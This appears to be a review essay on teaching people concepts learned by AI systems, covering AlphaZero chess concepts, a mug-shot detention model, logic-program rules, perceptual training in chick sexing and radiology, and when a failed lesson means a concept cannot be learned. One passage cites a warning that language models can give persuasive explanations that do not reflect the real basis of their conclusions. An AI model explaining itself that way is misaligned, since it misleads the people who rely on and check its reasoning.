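Most of the experiments so far taught ground-truth labels, so a learner could score well without picking up anything the model had learned. Chess engines, models of human decisions and programs that learn rules allow a more direct test. No human label determines which move a chess engine will rank highest in an unfamiliar position, or which of two invented faces a model will rate as more likely to be the face of someone a judge would jail. If people get better at giving the model's answer in such cases, they have probably learned something that came from the model.

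### Extracting a concept from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind system, learned chess by playing against itself, without human games, and became stronger than any person. Its neural network evaluates positions and suggests moves, and a search follows promising moves several turns ahead. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked inside AlphaZero for ideas that the world's best players did not already have.

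The researchers started with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero chose different moves. The versions were 75 rating points apart, so the stronger one would be expected to score about 61% against the weaker. An idea that distinguishes the two versions was probably learned late in training and is unlikely to be elementary.

For each position, the researchers compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with inferior lines that it had considered and rejected. They represented the concept behind the choice as a vector *v*, a list of weights on the network's internal units:

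$$\min_{v}\ \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \geq v \cdot z_t^{-} \ \text{ for every step } t$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ is the network's internal activity *t* moves into the chosen line, and $z_t^{-}$ is its activity at the same point in a rejected line. The quantity $\lVert v \rVert_1$ is the sum of the sizes of the weights, and keeping it small sets most of them to zero. (In practice the method must also require some minimum gap between the two sides, because a vector of zeros satisfies the formula as written.)

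Suppose the network had only three units, with activity (3, 1, 2) in the chosen line and (1, 2, 2) in the rejected one. The vector (0.5, 0, 0) gives the chosen line a score of 1.5 and the rejected line 0.5. No vector with a smaller total weight achieves a gap of 1, so the concept would consist of the first unit alone. One of the layers that Schut and colleagues searched has 16,384 units, and the vector has to achieve that gap at many steps at once.

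### A weaker network as the first pupil

Many vectors found this way are useless. A vector may fit only one position, or it may represent something every strong player already knows. Schut and colleagues therefore tried to teach each concept to another network before involving people.

They first collected prototypes, which are other positions where the same vector separates the chosen line from the rejected ones. The student was an earlier saved copy of AlphaZero, the latest one that picked the same best move as the finished system in fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. They trained the student to imitate AlphaZero's move preferences on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

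Students trained on prototypes improved much more than students trained on random positions. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, they performed as well on the concept as they would have after 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

A second filter tested for novelty. The researchers ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network and found the directions in which its activity varied for each set. They then tried to rebuild every concept vector from each set of directions:

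$$\text{novelty} = \text{error using human directions} - \text{error using AlphaZero directions}$$

They kept a concept only if this difference was positive for every number of directions they tried. This filter removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates.

A concept is therefore "novel" if it fits the patterns in AlphaZero's games better than the patterns in human games, with both represented by AlphaZero's own network. A grandmaster might still know an idea that rarely appears in recorded games.

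Testing concepts on a network student first saves grandmasters' time, but the network is an imperfect substitute for a person. It has the same design as its teacher and shares its early training, so it already represents chess in much the same way. A person might therefore struggle with a concept that the student learns easily, or understand from a one-sentence explanation a concept that the student fails to learn. The high rejection rate is also a poor measure of how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is unteachable, because many rejected vectors were probably not real concepts.

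### Four grandmasters

The human learners were four grandmasters from the top 0.004% of internationally ranked players, all with world championship titles. Each studied a different set of three or four concepts. They first solved four puzzles per concept, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines of play, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers randomly assigned puzzles to the first and last phases and never told the players which puzzles shared a concept. They counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the scores measure fidelity to AlphaZero.

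| Grandmaster | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the grandmasters matched AlphaZero on 25% of the puzzles before the lesson and 47% afterwards. These scores may understate what they noticed. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reports that grandmasters sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move and then chose another.

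The gain is less certain than the published statistics suggest. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, for a net gain of 11 puzzles. With those results, the standard error must be at least 0.32. The p-value is then at least about 0.02, and a test that counts only rises and falls gives 0.11.

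The study also had no control group. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lesson may have primed the players to look for complicated, counterintuitive moves in general, though they think players this experienced are less susceptible. They could have tested this by giving other grandmasters AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles, as they did with the network student. They describe the human study as a proof of concept.

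One puzzle illustrates what the players were learning. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further up the board, which provoked the opponent into pushing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakens the opponent's king, which lets White sacrifice the queen several moves later. Without it, White would be losing. The player who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

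Strong players already know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but how and when AlphaZero combines them is new. Pathologists likewise learned to recognise a new combination of familiar things, tumour cells beside fat. The chess result is therefore encouraging evidence that people can learn concepts just beyond expert knowledge, but it provides little evidence about concepts built from unfamiliar parts. It also depends on expertise that few people have. Schut and colleagues chose top players because they suspected that nobody else could learn such ideas from examples alone.

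The game of Go provides evidence from many more players. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), human players have improved since superhuman programs appeared, by breaking away from traditional strategies. Nobody controlled what those players studied, so their improvement can't be traced to particular concepts.

### Faces that a model expects judges to jail

The grandmasters never had to put the concepts into words, but Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, wanted learners to do so because a named feature can become a scientific hypothesis.

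Ludwig and Mullainathan trained a network on mug shots from Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, to predict whether a judge would keep the defendant in jail until trial. The network models judges' behaviour, and they stress that it is not a guide to how defendants will behave. Detention rates differed by 20 percentage points between the quarter of defendants it rated most likely to be detained and the quarter it rated least likely. Age, gender, race, skin tone and the facial traits that psychologists had already studied explained only 22% of the variation in its predictions.

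People could barely do the same task. In one test, they saw pairs of real mug shots, matched for gender, race and approximate age, and guessed which defendant the judge had jailed. They received feedback after each pair but were right only 51.4% of the time over the last 40 of 50 pairs.

Highlighting pixels did not help with faces. When Ludwig and Mullainathan highlighted the pixels that mattered to a network that estimates age, the highlights covered nearly the whole face. They generated pairs of faces instead. An image generator trained on the mug shots produced a face, and an algorithm changed it in the direction that most raised or lowered the predicted chance of detention. The algorithm could make only changes that the generator could produce, which kept the results realistic. In one pair, the model predicted a 13% chance of detention for one version of the face and 41% for the other,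 compared with an average of 23%.

The researchers first checked the procedure using age. They told participants only that the two faces in each pair differed in some hidden way. With feedback, participants chose the older face 97.8% of the time, and 81.5% of their descriptions mentioned age or hair colour.

For detention, 54 people each judged 50 pairs of faces. The correct answer was the face that the model rated higher. People received feedback after each guess and a small payment for each correct answer. Their accuracy began close to chance and reached 67% after 30 pairs. This is also a fidelity score, since it measures how often people agreed with the model. Each pair was new to the person when they guessed, which rules out simple memorisation.

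The 67% is hard to compare with the 51.4% for real mug shots because the two tasks differ in more than the images. The people who saw real mug shots were predicting judges' decisions, which are noisy, while the others were predicting the model's output. The generated pairs also leave out most of the irrelevant differences between two real people. A better comparison would show learners real mug shots and give them the model's ratings as feedback. Ludwig and Mullainathan did not report testing the trained participants on real faces afterwards, so we don't know how much of their learning would carry over.

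### Naming what the model responds to

After the 50 pairs, participants described the differences they had seen. Nearly 40% mentioned how well groomed the person looked. To check that the model responds to grooming, Ludwig and Mullainathan had 343 other people rate how well groomed defendants looked in 32,881 real mug shots. The model predicted lower chances of detention for better-groomed defendants.

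The researchers then trained a new model on defendants matched for grooming and skin tone, and generated new pairs from it. This time, about 22% of participants' comments referred to a wider or fuller face. Fuller faces also had lower predicted chances of detention.

Both features were related to judges' detention decisions. Detention rates differed by 5.5 percentage points between the best- and worst-groomed quarters of defendants, and by 7 points between the fullest and thinnest faces. Staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society had not known about either link. Ludwig and Mullainathan don't claim to have shown that grooming or a full face causes judges to be lenient.

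Outsiders named the features, which matters because researchers who inspect generated images themselves may see whatever they expect to see. A feature is much more likely to have come from the model when many participants who know nothing about the project name it independently.

However, people had learned only a small part of the model's concept. Grooming and facial fullness together explain about 6% of the variation in its predictions for real mug shots. If the scores follow bell curves, someone who judged both features perfectly would pick the face that the model rates higher in about 58% of random pairs. Adding all the previously known features raises the explained share to 27%. The rest may be partly noise in the model and partly features that nobody has yet isolated.

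The procedure can also find only features that people can put into words. Ludwig and Mullainathan accept that it can't produce wholly new concepts that people don't yet understand. If a participant learned to use a feature without being able to describe it, their score would rise during the task, but the feature would never reach the list of hypotheses.

### Rules that a program has written down

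Some systems produce concepts in words, or in a form that is easy to put into words. Inductive logic programming, for instance, searches for a set of logical rules that fits every example it is given. The rules can describe relations, such as "X is a grandparent of Y if X is a parent of one of Y's parents". Researchers have used such systems to test Michie's ultra-strong criterion, which requires people taught by the machine to outperform people who study only the examples.

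Muggleton and colleagues ran the first of these trials in 2018. According to King's summary, participants could not reliably work out a relational concept from the examples, but they could apply the machine's written definition to new cases. People can therefore adopt a machine's rule by reading it, at least when the rule is simple.

A written rule can also make people perform worse. For the 2020 study *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues invented the Island Game, a version of noughts and crosses disguised because most people already know the original. Players take turns occupying cells and win by holding three cells on the same island or three with the same resource. A program called MIPlain learned a winning strategy, and participants saw its rules as text and pictures alongside examples. They then chose between two moves in new positions.

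MIPlain's rules count pairs, meaning two of a player's marks in a line whose third cell is empty:

- To win at once, make the move that completes a line.
- To win on your next turn, make a move that leaves you with two pairs and your opponent with none. The opponent can block only one of them.
- To win a turn later than that, make a move that creates exactly one pair, so that your opponent has to block it and you can then create two.

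Counting pairs saves a lot of mental work. In an earlier version of the program, the second rule didn't mention pairs and was to make a move after which no reply by the opponent could prevent a win. Checking this halfway through a game of noughts and crosses means considering four replies and up to three moves after each, or as many as 12 positions. With the pair rule, the player only has to look at the board after the first move.

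Ai, Muggleton and colleagues concluded that people can benefit only from rules that are short and easy to carry out. They call this range the cognitive window and define it by limits on the complexity of the rule's description and on how much a person has to keep in mind while applying it. People given rules inside the window did significantly better than people who taught themselves, while those given rules outside it did significantly worse. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) restates the first limit as a conjecture that a rule does harm when learning it requires searching through more possibilities than working memory can manage.

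A similar problem arose decades earlier, when programs that learned to judge chess endgames produced decision trees so complex that chess experts struggled to understand them. One later project limited each definition to about seven clauses, a number taken from a well-known estimate of short-term memory capacity.

The two versions of the Island Game strategy recommend much the same moves but make very different demands on a player. How easily people learn a concept therefore depends partly on how the teacher expresses it, and a failed lesson may mean only that the machine's description was clumsy. Teaching the parts in a sensible order can also help. In the 2022 work, explanations given in sequence helped people rediscover merge sort, a standard method of sorting a list. But people knew merge sort and the strategy for noughts and crosses long before any machine learned them, so these trials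 are good evidence about how to teach a machine's rules but much weaker evidence about whether people can learn something that only a machine knows.

### Explanations written by language models

Experts wrote the explanation templates for all these trials by hand. Language models could do this automatically, and *AI Finds A Way* notes that superhuman models can now explain their actions in English. King warns that language models can produce persuasive explanations that don't reflect the real basis of their conclusions. In their 2025 trial, Ai, Langer and colleagues tested the separate question of whether explanations written by language models teach people anything.

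They taught a strategy for choosing informative tests. Participants saw a diagram of an electrical circuit with one faulty component, and chose a point at which to supply extra power. Whether the bulb then lights up shows which part of the circuit contains the fault. If *p* is the share of possible faults in the smaller of the two groups that a test separates, the expected information from the test is

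$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

With eight possible faults, a test that splits them into two groups of four gives 1 bit of information, while one that separates a single fault from the other seven gives 0.54 bits. The researchers rescaled the scores so that the best available test always got 1.

A logic-learning system had learned this strategy from small circuits. Language models then translated its programs into English explanations, and other language models graded them. The researchers checked the top-rated explanations and chose three for the lesson. Of the 144 participants in the analysis, 40 had only practice with feedback, 62 also read the generated explanations, and 42 read short explanations by experts instead. All participants then solved 15 new problems about circuits, blocked water pipes and finding a number in an ordered list.

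The planned analysis found no significant difference between the three groups in any domain (p = 0.32 for circuits, 0.85 for water pipes and 0.41 for lists). Neither kind of explanation met the ultra-strong criterion. With groups of this size, the analysis could reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or larger, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

In an exploratory analysis of the circuit problems, Ai, Langer and colleagues looked only at the 56 people who had done well on their first trial. Within this subgroup, those who had read the expert explanations outscored those with practice alone by 1.08 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Those who had read the generated explanations did not differ significantly from those with practice alone (p = 0.75).

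This result is worth testing in another experiment, but it is not yet established. If the subgroup was divided in the same proportions as the full sample, only about 16 people had read the expert explanations and another 16 had practice alone, and the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 0.3 to 1.8 standard deviations. The first trial also seems to have come after the lesson, so the explanations may have influenced who counted as a strong starter. For lists, a similar advantage appeared only among strong starters who read slowly. For water pipes, it appeared only among those who read quickly, only on the harder problems, and fell just short of significance. Researchers who divide their data in this many ways will often find a large effect somewhere by chance.

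Language models rated the generated explanations above the handwritten templates from the Island Game and merge sort trials, although the templates had helped people and the generated explanations did not. They marked the templates down for lacking context and depth. Ai, Langer and colleagues think the generated explanations failed to help because they were too long and complex, which fits the idea of a cognitive window.

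Errors in the explanations may also have played a part. According to one of the three generated explanations, certain components may be faulty whatever the test shows. These seem to include components before the test point, but under the task's instructions, those components are working if the bulb stays dark. The language models that wrote the explanations date from early 2025, and newer ones might avoid such mistakes. The trial can't separate the effect of an explanation's length from that of its errors.

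## How far can training stretch human visual discrimination?

People can already see everything they need in a chess position or a written rule, but an untrained person can easily miss a faint difference in a medical scan. Practice sometimes changes this through perceptual learning, a lasting improvement in telling stimuli apart, often without the learner being able to describe what has changed. Experiments on perceptual learning usually run for hundreds or thousands of trials, whereas many of the image experiments above gave people twenty examples or fewer. A concept that looks unlearnable after twenty examples may need more practice, or it may depend on something that people can't see however long they practise.

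Johnston et al. (2020) list fine judgements that improve with practice, including those of a stimulus's orientation, the relative position of two marks, contrast and the spacing of stripes. But Sha, Toh and colleagues (2020) explain in *Perceptual learning in the identification of lung cancer in chest radiographs* that someone who practises with one orientation, or in one part of the visual field, often improves only for that orientation or location. Learning this narrow would be of little use for a model concept, which people have to apply to images they have never seen.

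### Sexing day-old chicks

Hatcheries sort chicks by sex within hours of hatching, because egg producers don't want to feed males. The visible difference is in a pinhead-sized bump inside the vent. Professional sexers look at it for about half a second and are right more than 98% of the time. They say they often have no idea how they decide, according to Horsey's *The art of chicken sexing* (2002).

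Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, watched and interviewed a man who had sexed 55 million chicks over 50 years. They asked him to circle the critical area in each of 18 photographs, then compared the circled areas. The circled area was convex in males and flat or concave in females. They put this on an instruction sheet that takes about a minute to read, and tested 36 students and staff who knew nothing about chicks.

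| Group | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Novices who read the sheet in between | 60.5% | 84% |
| Novices who did not | 59% | 54% |
| Five professionals | 72% | not tested again |

Both tests used the same 18 photographs, but familiarity with the pictures can't explain the gain, because nobody received feedback and the uninstructed group didn't improve.

The comparison with professionals overstates how close the novices came to professional skill. The photographer had chosen rare and difficult types, and a sexer with a live chick can squeeze the bump to make its shape clearer. The five professionals reported being right 99.4% of the time at work. The sheet also didn't cover how to hold and open a chick.

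The pattern of mistakes is better evidence of what the novices had learned. Before the instruction, which pictures the novices got right correlated only weakly with which ones the professionals got right (0.21). Afterwards the correlation was 0.82. The novices had started to make the professionals' mistakes, which suggests that both groups were judging the same contour. None of the five professionals, however, remembered seeing a simple diagram during training. All had learned by sorting live birds while an expert checked them.

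Biederman and Shiffrar think the lesson was so quick because a convex shape looks convex from almost any angle, and people easily notice contrasts of this kind. People are slower and less accurate when they judge amounts, such as length or degree of curvature. If a model sorts images by a contrast in kind, such as whether a shape is convex, a teacher may only have to point it out. If the model relies on a slightly tighter curve, pointing shows learners where to look, but they probably still need practice to judge the curve.

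Even in chick sexing, one contrast isn't enough to sex every chick. The professionals estimated that they needed about 2.4 months to reach 95% accuracy and 3.3 years to reach their best, at roughly a million chicks a year. The last four percentage points therefore took far more examples than improving from chance to 95%. Most of that time went to learning types that sexers seldom see. Biederman and Shiffrar suggest that an album of these rare types would shorten the process, and a teaching algorithm with a large image collection could easily assemble one.

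### Hundreds of X-rays

Tumours on a chest X-ray are harder to point out because they look much like the tissue around them. *Perceptual learning of the detection of features in X-ray images* (Sowden, Davies and Roling, 2000) describes an early study that trained novices to find clusters of tiny calcium specks, a possible sign of cancer, in 60 mammograms. According to Sha and colleagues, the novices went through the set three times a day for four days, clicking on the cluster and receiving feedback. They improved, mostly in the first two days. On the fifth day they saw the same mammograms with light and dark reversed. They did better than on the first day but worse than on the fourth, so some of the learning was tied to the appearance of the training images. The study did not test new mammograms.

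Sha and colleagues did test new images. Sixty novices each completed 720 training trials over four days. On each trial they saw a normal and a cancerous chest X-ray side by side, clicked on the one they thought was cancerous, and then clicked on the tumour, with feedback after each click. In the tests, they saw one X-ray at a time and got no feedback.

Studies of this kind measure performance by

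$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false alarm rate})$$

where the hit rate is the share of abnormal images that a person calls abnormal, the false alarm rate is the share of normal images they call abnormal, and *z* converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve. Guessing gives a $d'$ of 0. A person with 69% hits and 31% false alarms has a $d'$ of about 1, which corresponds to 69% accuracy if half the images are abnormal. The measure separates the ability to tell images apart from a general readiness to answer "abnormal".

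Before training, the novices were guessing. Afterwards, their average $d'$ on new X-rays was about 0.8, equivalent to roughly 66% accuracy. The 36 people who were tested after each day made about two-thirds of their gain on the first day, over 180 trials. People who repeatedly saw 30 normal and 30 cancerous images did about as well on new X-rays as people who saw twice as many images half as often.

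Some of what people learned didn't help them classify new images. When Sha and colleagues showed them X-rays with the tumour cut out, they could still classify the images they had trained on, presumably because they remembered details such as an unusually dark rib cage, but they couldn't classify new ones. When shown only a small square containing the tumour and a little of its surroundings, they improved on new images too, so they had probably learned the contrast between a tumour and the tissue next to it.

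Even after training, people seemed unable to detect the faintest tumours. On new images, they called 41% of those with the faintest tumours abnormal, the same rate as for normal X-rays, compared with 66% of those with the most obvious tumours. But these rates imply a $d'$ of only about 0.4, half the figure for whole X-rays, so they probably include the tests in which people saw only part of an image. People may have done better with the faintest tumours when they saw the whole X-ray.

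Novices learn easier material much faster. Sha and colleagues describe a study of hip and pelvis fractures in which the five best novices reached about 90% after several hundred trials, comparable to qualified radiologists. Hegdé (2020), in *Deep learning can be used to train naïve, nonprofessional observers*, trained people on mammograms with obvious cancers until they met a set standard, which took between 288 and 936 images. They reached a $d'$ of 2.5, or about 89% accuracy, but this result describes only the people who succeeded, because four others dropped out before meeting the standard.

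Kellman and Krasne's adaptive modules try to make such practice more efficient. Each module chooses the next category based on the learner's speed and accuracy, and stops showing a category once the learner has named it correctly and quickly three times in a row. In *Multiple expressions of “expert” abnormality gist in novices following perceptual learning* (2023), DiGirolamo, DiDominica and colleagues report that an earlier group of medical students improved by about 13% after about 17 minutes with a module on skin tissue. They gave the same module to 20 undergraduates without medical training, who had to tell normal tissue from four kinds of disease. The undergraduates took 45 minutes and saw about 315 images on average.

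Learners then scored 42% on new images, where guessing would give 20%. They had clearly learned something but were far from mastering the categories, partly because a category was dropped after three correct answers in a row. If answers are independent, someone who is right only 42% of the time will get three in a row after about 22 images on average, so a learner can meet this rule by luck unless the time limit is strict.

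### Which examples should come first?

The memory models discussed earlier imply that people learn better from clear examples. Hornsby and Love (2014) tested this in *Improved classification of mammograms following idealized training*. They trained one group only on mammograms that other people had found relatively easy to classify, and reported that this improved classification.

Putting easy images first is a different matter from leaving hard ones out. Roads, Xu and colleagues (2018), in *The easy-to-hard training advantage with real-world medical images*, compared two orders for teaching students to tell melanomas from harmless skin growths. To estimate how hard each image was, they asked 112 people which images looked alike and used the answers to estimate a similarity *s* between every pair. An image's ease is the share of its total similarity that comes from its own category:

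$$e_i = \frac{\sum_{j \in \text{same category}} s(i,j)}{\sum_{k \neq i} s(i,k)}$$

The hardest harmless growths in the lesson had an average ease of 0.43, so they looked more like melanomas than like other harmless growths.

Sixty-two students then completed 384 training trials with the same 96 images. Half the students worked from easy to hard and half from hard to easy. Both groups improved, and their scores on 48 new images did not differ significantly. The study had only enough people to detect a large difference reliably. It also had no group that saw the images in random order, so it can't show whether either order is better than a random one.

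Two results weakly favoured starting with easy images. Halfway through, when both groups were studying the same medium-difficulty images, the students who had begun with easy ones did considerably better. Two weeks later, they had also forgotten less about the easy and medium test images, though not about the hard ones. This fits the L-WISE trials, in which the choice of images seemed to matter more than their order.

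The ease scores hardly predicted which test images students got right before training (a correlation of 0.15), but predicted this well afterwards (0.66). Students had learned the main pattern, and the images they still got wrong tended to resemble the other category. Nothing suggests that 384 trials gave them a new way of seeing that separated these images.

More recent evidence also favours easy examples. Rahman, Newton and Wammes (2026), in *Gist-first Learning Facilitates Category Abstraction Across GAN-generated Scene Space*, taught people to sort computer-generated pictures of rooms. One group saw mostly clear cases and the other saw mostly borderline ones. The group that saw mostly clear cases did better even on the hardest pictures, although the other group had seen three times as many of them. It also did better on two of the three tests with new pictures. However, rooms are familiar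 to everyone, so the result may not carry over to scans.

### The gist of abnormality

Radiologists sometimes say that a scan looks bad before they have found anything wrong with it. Researchers call this first impression the gist of abnormality. It is especially relevant to model concepts because it seems to have no location that a teacher could point to, unlike the bump that chick sexers look for.

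*A half second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases* (Evans, Haygood and colleagues, 2016) reported four experiments with 49 radiologists who specialised in breast imaging. They saw each mammogram for half a second, marked the most likely place for an abnormality on a blank outline, and rated how abnormal the image was. In one experiment they instead saw patches, each about an eighth of a breast, and gave only a rating. The last column of the table converts $d'$ into the accuracy an unbiased person would have if half the images were abnormal.

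| Shown for half a second | $d'$ | Equivalent accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One breast with a visible lesion | 1.16 | 72% |
| The opposite, apparently healthy breast | 0.59 | 62% |
| Patch containing the lesion | 1.47 | 77% |
| Patch of the same breast without the lesion | 0.33 | 57% |
| Patch of the opposite breast | 0.40 | 58% |
| Both breasts, unaltered | 1.06 | 70% |
| Both breasts, fine detail only | 0.97 | 69% |
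| Both breasts, coarse pattern only | 0.26 | 55% |

All of these scores are above chance, but when radiologists marked where the lesion was, they did no better than someone marking the outline at random. The signal they detected seems to lie in the tissue's fine texture, since removing the coarse pattern made no significant difference, while removing the fine detail took away most of their ability.

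The signal is also spread widely. If eight patches gave independent evidence, a $d'$ of 0.33 to 0.40 per patch would combine to about 0.9 to 1.1 for a whole breast. The measured $d'$ for the opposite breast was 0.59, so the patches probably contain much of the same information.

Evans and colleagues considered two simpler explanations. Radiologists might have noticed that the two breasts didn't match, but they could do the task with only one breast on the screen. They might also have judged by tissue density, a known risk factor for cancer. This explanation is harder to dismiss because density alone would have given a similar score for the opposite breast. But the abnormality ratings hardly correlated with density ratings made by other radiologists, which suggests that the abnormality ratings were based on something other than density.

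Later work found the same signal in other images. In *Radiologists can detect the 'gist' of breast cancer before any overt signs* (Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues, 2018), 20 of 23 radiologists picked it up, even in mammograms taken before any cancer was visible. *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse* (Raat, Farr and colleagues, 2021) found that the signal was weak and that radiologists did better than untrained people. Software can partly reproduce radiologists' first impression. *Computer-extracted global radiomic features can predict the radiologists' first impression* (2023) predicted their ratings from measurements taken across the whole mammogram.

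### Can novices learn the gist?

Untrained people perform at chance when they see mammograms for a fraction of a second. In *Using global feedback to induce learning of gist of abnormality in mammograms*, Raat, Kyle-Davidson and Evans (2023) gave 15 untrained people much more practice than any teaching experiment described so far. Each person rated about 6,500 mammograms over nine sessions, and after each rating learned whether the mammogram was normal or abnormal, but not where any lesion was. Many of the abnormal mammograms had no visible lesion, because they showed the breast opposite a cancer or came from years before the diagnosis. Participants took the same test of 200 other mammograms before training, straight afterwards, and 7 to 10 days later.

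Averaged across all participants, $d'$ rose from 0.27 to 0.38 and then fell to 0.26. The rise, equivalent to an increase in accuracy from about 55% to 58%, was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). A second measure, which doesn't depend on where people drew the line between normal and abnormal, barely changed.

Raat and colleagues then looked separately at the nine people whose scores tended to rise over the nine training sessions. These learners improved significantly on the test, by 0.21, but about a week later they were no longer significantly above their starting level. Right after training, their $d'$ for mammograms without a visible lesion was 0.57, almost the same as the 0.59 radiologists scored for the opposite breast in 2016.

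That match is less impressive than it looks, because the two groups saw different mammograms and the nine learners were already above chance on images without lesions before training. Selecting people because they improved during training also makes them likely to look better afterwards. Raat and colleagues simulated people who answered at random and found no such effect. This rules out pure luck, but some participants may have tried harder as the study went on.

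Learners could also have picked up some difference between hospitals or machines instead of a sign of cancer, because the mammograms taken before a diagnosis came from a different collection from all the normal ones. These mammograms made up half of the lesion-free abnormal images in the test. Evans and colleagues used mammograms from only one hospital, so this problem doesn't affect the radiologists' results.

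Raat and colleagues also compared the learners with a neural network built to detect breast cancer. During training, the correlation between the learners' ratings and the network's scores rose from 0.11 to 0.21, although the learners never saw the network's answers. For a version of the network that also examined small patches, the correlation rose from 0.20 to 0.32. We would expect these increases if the learners and the network were both partly right about which women had cancer, so they are weak evidence of a shared concept.

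DiGirolamo and colleagues had more success with skin tissue. After the 45-minute module, their 20 students saw tissue images for half a second and judged whether each was normal. Their $d'$ was 1.06 overall and 1.03 for images they had never seen. It was still 0.68 when they said they were only guessing, so they had some knowledge they weren't aware of. They also chose the correct disease from the four kinds 35% of the time, against 25% by chance.

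But the study neither tested the students before the lesson nor included an untrained group, and diseased tissue may look odd even to people who have never studied it. The module also outlined the diseased area after each answer, so the students had more help than the mammogram group and were probably learning visible signs of disease. The trial shows that people can classify tissue at a glance after a short lesson, but it is weaker evidence that they can learn a signal that has no specific location in the image.

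### What training can't reach

Trained experts set a minimum for what people can learn. If radiologists can detect a faint texture, human vision is capable of it, even if a nine-session course fails to teach it. Their scores don't set a maximum, because most radiologists have never practised on that texture with immediate feedback. *Look how far we have come* (2023), a review of an Australian training programme, reports that 83% of radiologists who regularly worked through test sets of mammograms became better at finding lesions.

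The eye sets the firmest limit on what training can achieve. Under good conditions, people can resolve at most about 60 pairs of light and dark stripes per degree of the visual field, and they can't see stripes at all if the contrast is below roughly half a percent. Practice can lower the contrast threshold, but it can't teach people to distinguish two images that produce the same signal in the eye. A model receives pixel values directly, so it doesn't have this limit. It can use a difference of one brightness level spread over thousands of pixels, or the changes, invisible to people, that completely alter an ordinary network's output.

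This limit applies to an image as displayed, and magnifying the image or raising its contrast may make the feature visible. A fair test of a model concept should therefore show people the information the model had. In the comparison by Raat and colleagues, the network received mammograms with more pixels and more shades of grey than the people did. Since the gist of abnormality seems to lie in fine detail, shrinking the images may have removed some of what people were supposed to learn.

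Researchers can test whether people can see a feature without teaching them the category. They can show two versions of an image that differ only in that feature, side by side and without a time limit, and ask people which has more of it. Two ordinary mammograms wouldn't work for this test because they differ in many visible ways unrelated to cancer. If people still can't tell the two versions apart after practice with feedback, the experimenter needs a better display before trying to teach the category.

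People who pass that check can still be held back by other limits, such as attention. *Confocal Microscopy for Intraoperative Margin Assessment of Lumpectomies by Surgeons* (2025) describes a surgeon who learned to recognise cancer in microscope images of breast tissue. After 74 minutes of training, the surgeon scored 90% or 100% on small regions that someone else had selected, but only 55% on the first full images, where the surgeon had to search the whole image for cancer.

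Forgetting also limits what training can achieve. The students who studied skin growths had lost some of their skill after two weeks, and the people who studied mammograms had lost most of their gain after about one week. Raat and colleagues note that radiologists' ability to detect the gist depends on how many cases they have read in the past year, not on their years of experience. A clinician who learns a faint texture from a model may therefore have to keep practising to retain it, while a contrast that fits on an instruction sheet is easy to look up again.

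Training time is the hardest limit to judge. With chest X-rays, 180 trials brought novices well above chance, while 6,500 mammograms produced little lasting improvement in detecting the gist of abnormality. Even that much practice might fail because people learn a faint signal slowly when the only feedback is "normal" or "abnormal." Individual results also varied, with six of the 15 mammogram trainees showing no improvement over the nine sessions. Nobody knows whether those six needed more practice or could never have learned the signal.

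## When learners fail, is the concept unlearnable or the teaching poor?

A concept is learnable if some lesson can teach it to some people, given enough time. One well-controlled success is therefore enough to prove a concept learnable under the conditions of that experiment. A failure shows only that those learners did not learn the concept from that teacher in the training time they had. They might have learned it from another teacher or with another month of training.

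A lesson can fail for many reasons. The model of the learner may be wrong, as it was when people who studied lines close to a boundary did worse than people who studied random lines. The teacher's feature space may not match the way people see. An explanation may be too complicated to use, like the noughts-and-crosses rules that fell outside the cognitive window. Noisy labels can prevent learning, as they did in the alien egg experiment. Learners may need more practice or may not care enough to try. The information may also lie below the threshold of human vision. Only a perceptual limit like this would make the concept itself hard to learn, and even then a better display might help.

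### How much should one failure count?

The weight of a failure depends on how often the same teacher succeeds. Take a concept that, before the experiment, is equally likely to be learnable or unlearnable. Suppose the teacher gets people past a set score on 60% of learnable concepts. It also does so on 5% of unlearnable ones, through luck or an unintended clue in the images. After one failure, the probability that the concept is learnable is

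$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.40}{0.5 \times 0.40 + 0.5 \times 0.95} = 0.30$$

The same calculation covers other results:

| Evidence | Probability that the concept is learnable |
|---|---|
| One failure | 30% |
| Three independent failures | 7% |
| Three failures, mostly due to a shared flaw | 26% |
| Three independent failures, then one success | 47% |
| Three independent failures, then two successes | 91% |
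| One failure by a teacher that succeeds on 90% of learnable concepts | 10% |
| One failure by a teacher that succeeds on 10% of learnable concepts | 49% |

The shared-flaw calculation assumes that three-quarters of the teachers' failures on learnable concepts have the same cause, such as an unsuitable feature space. Under that assumption, if a researcher runs three algorithms on features from one network and all three fail, the second and third failures add very little evidence that the concept is unlearnable.

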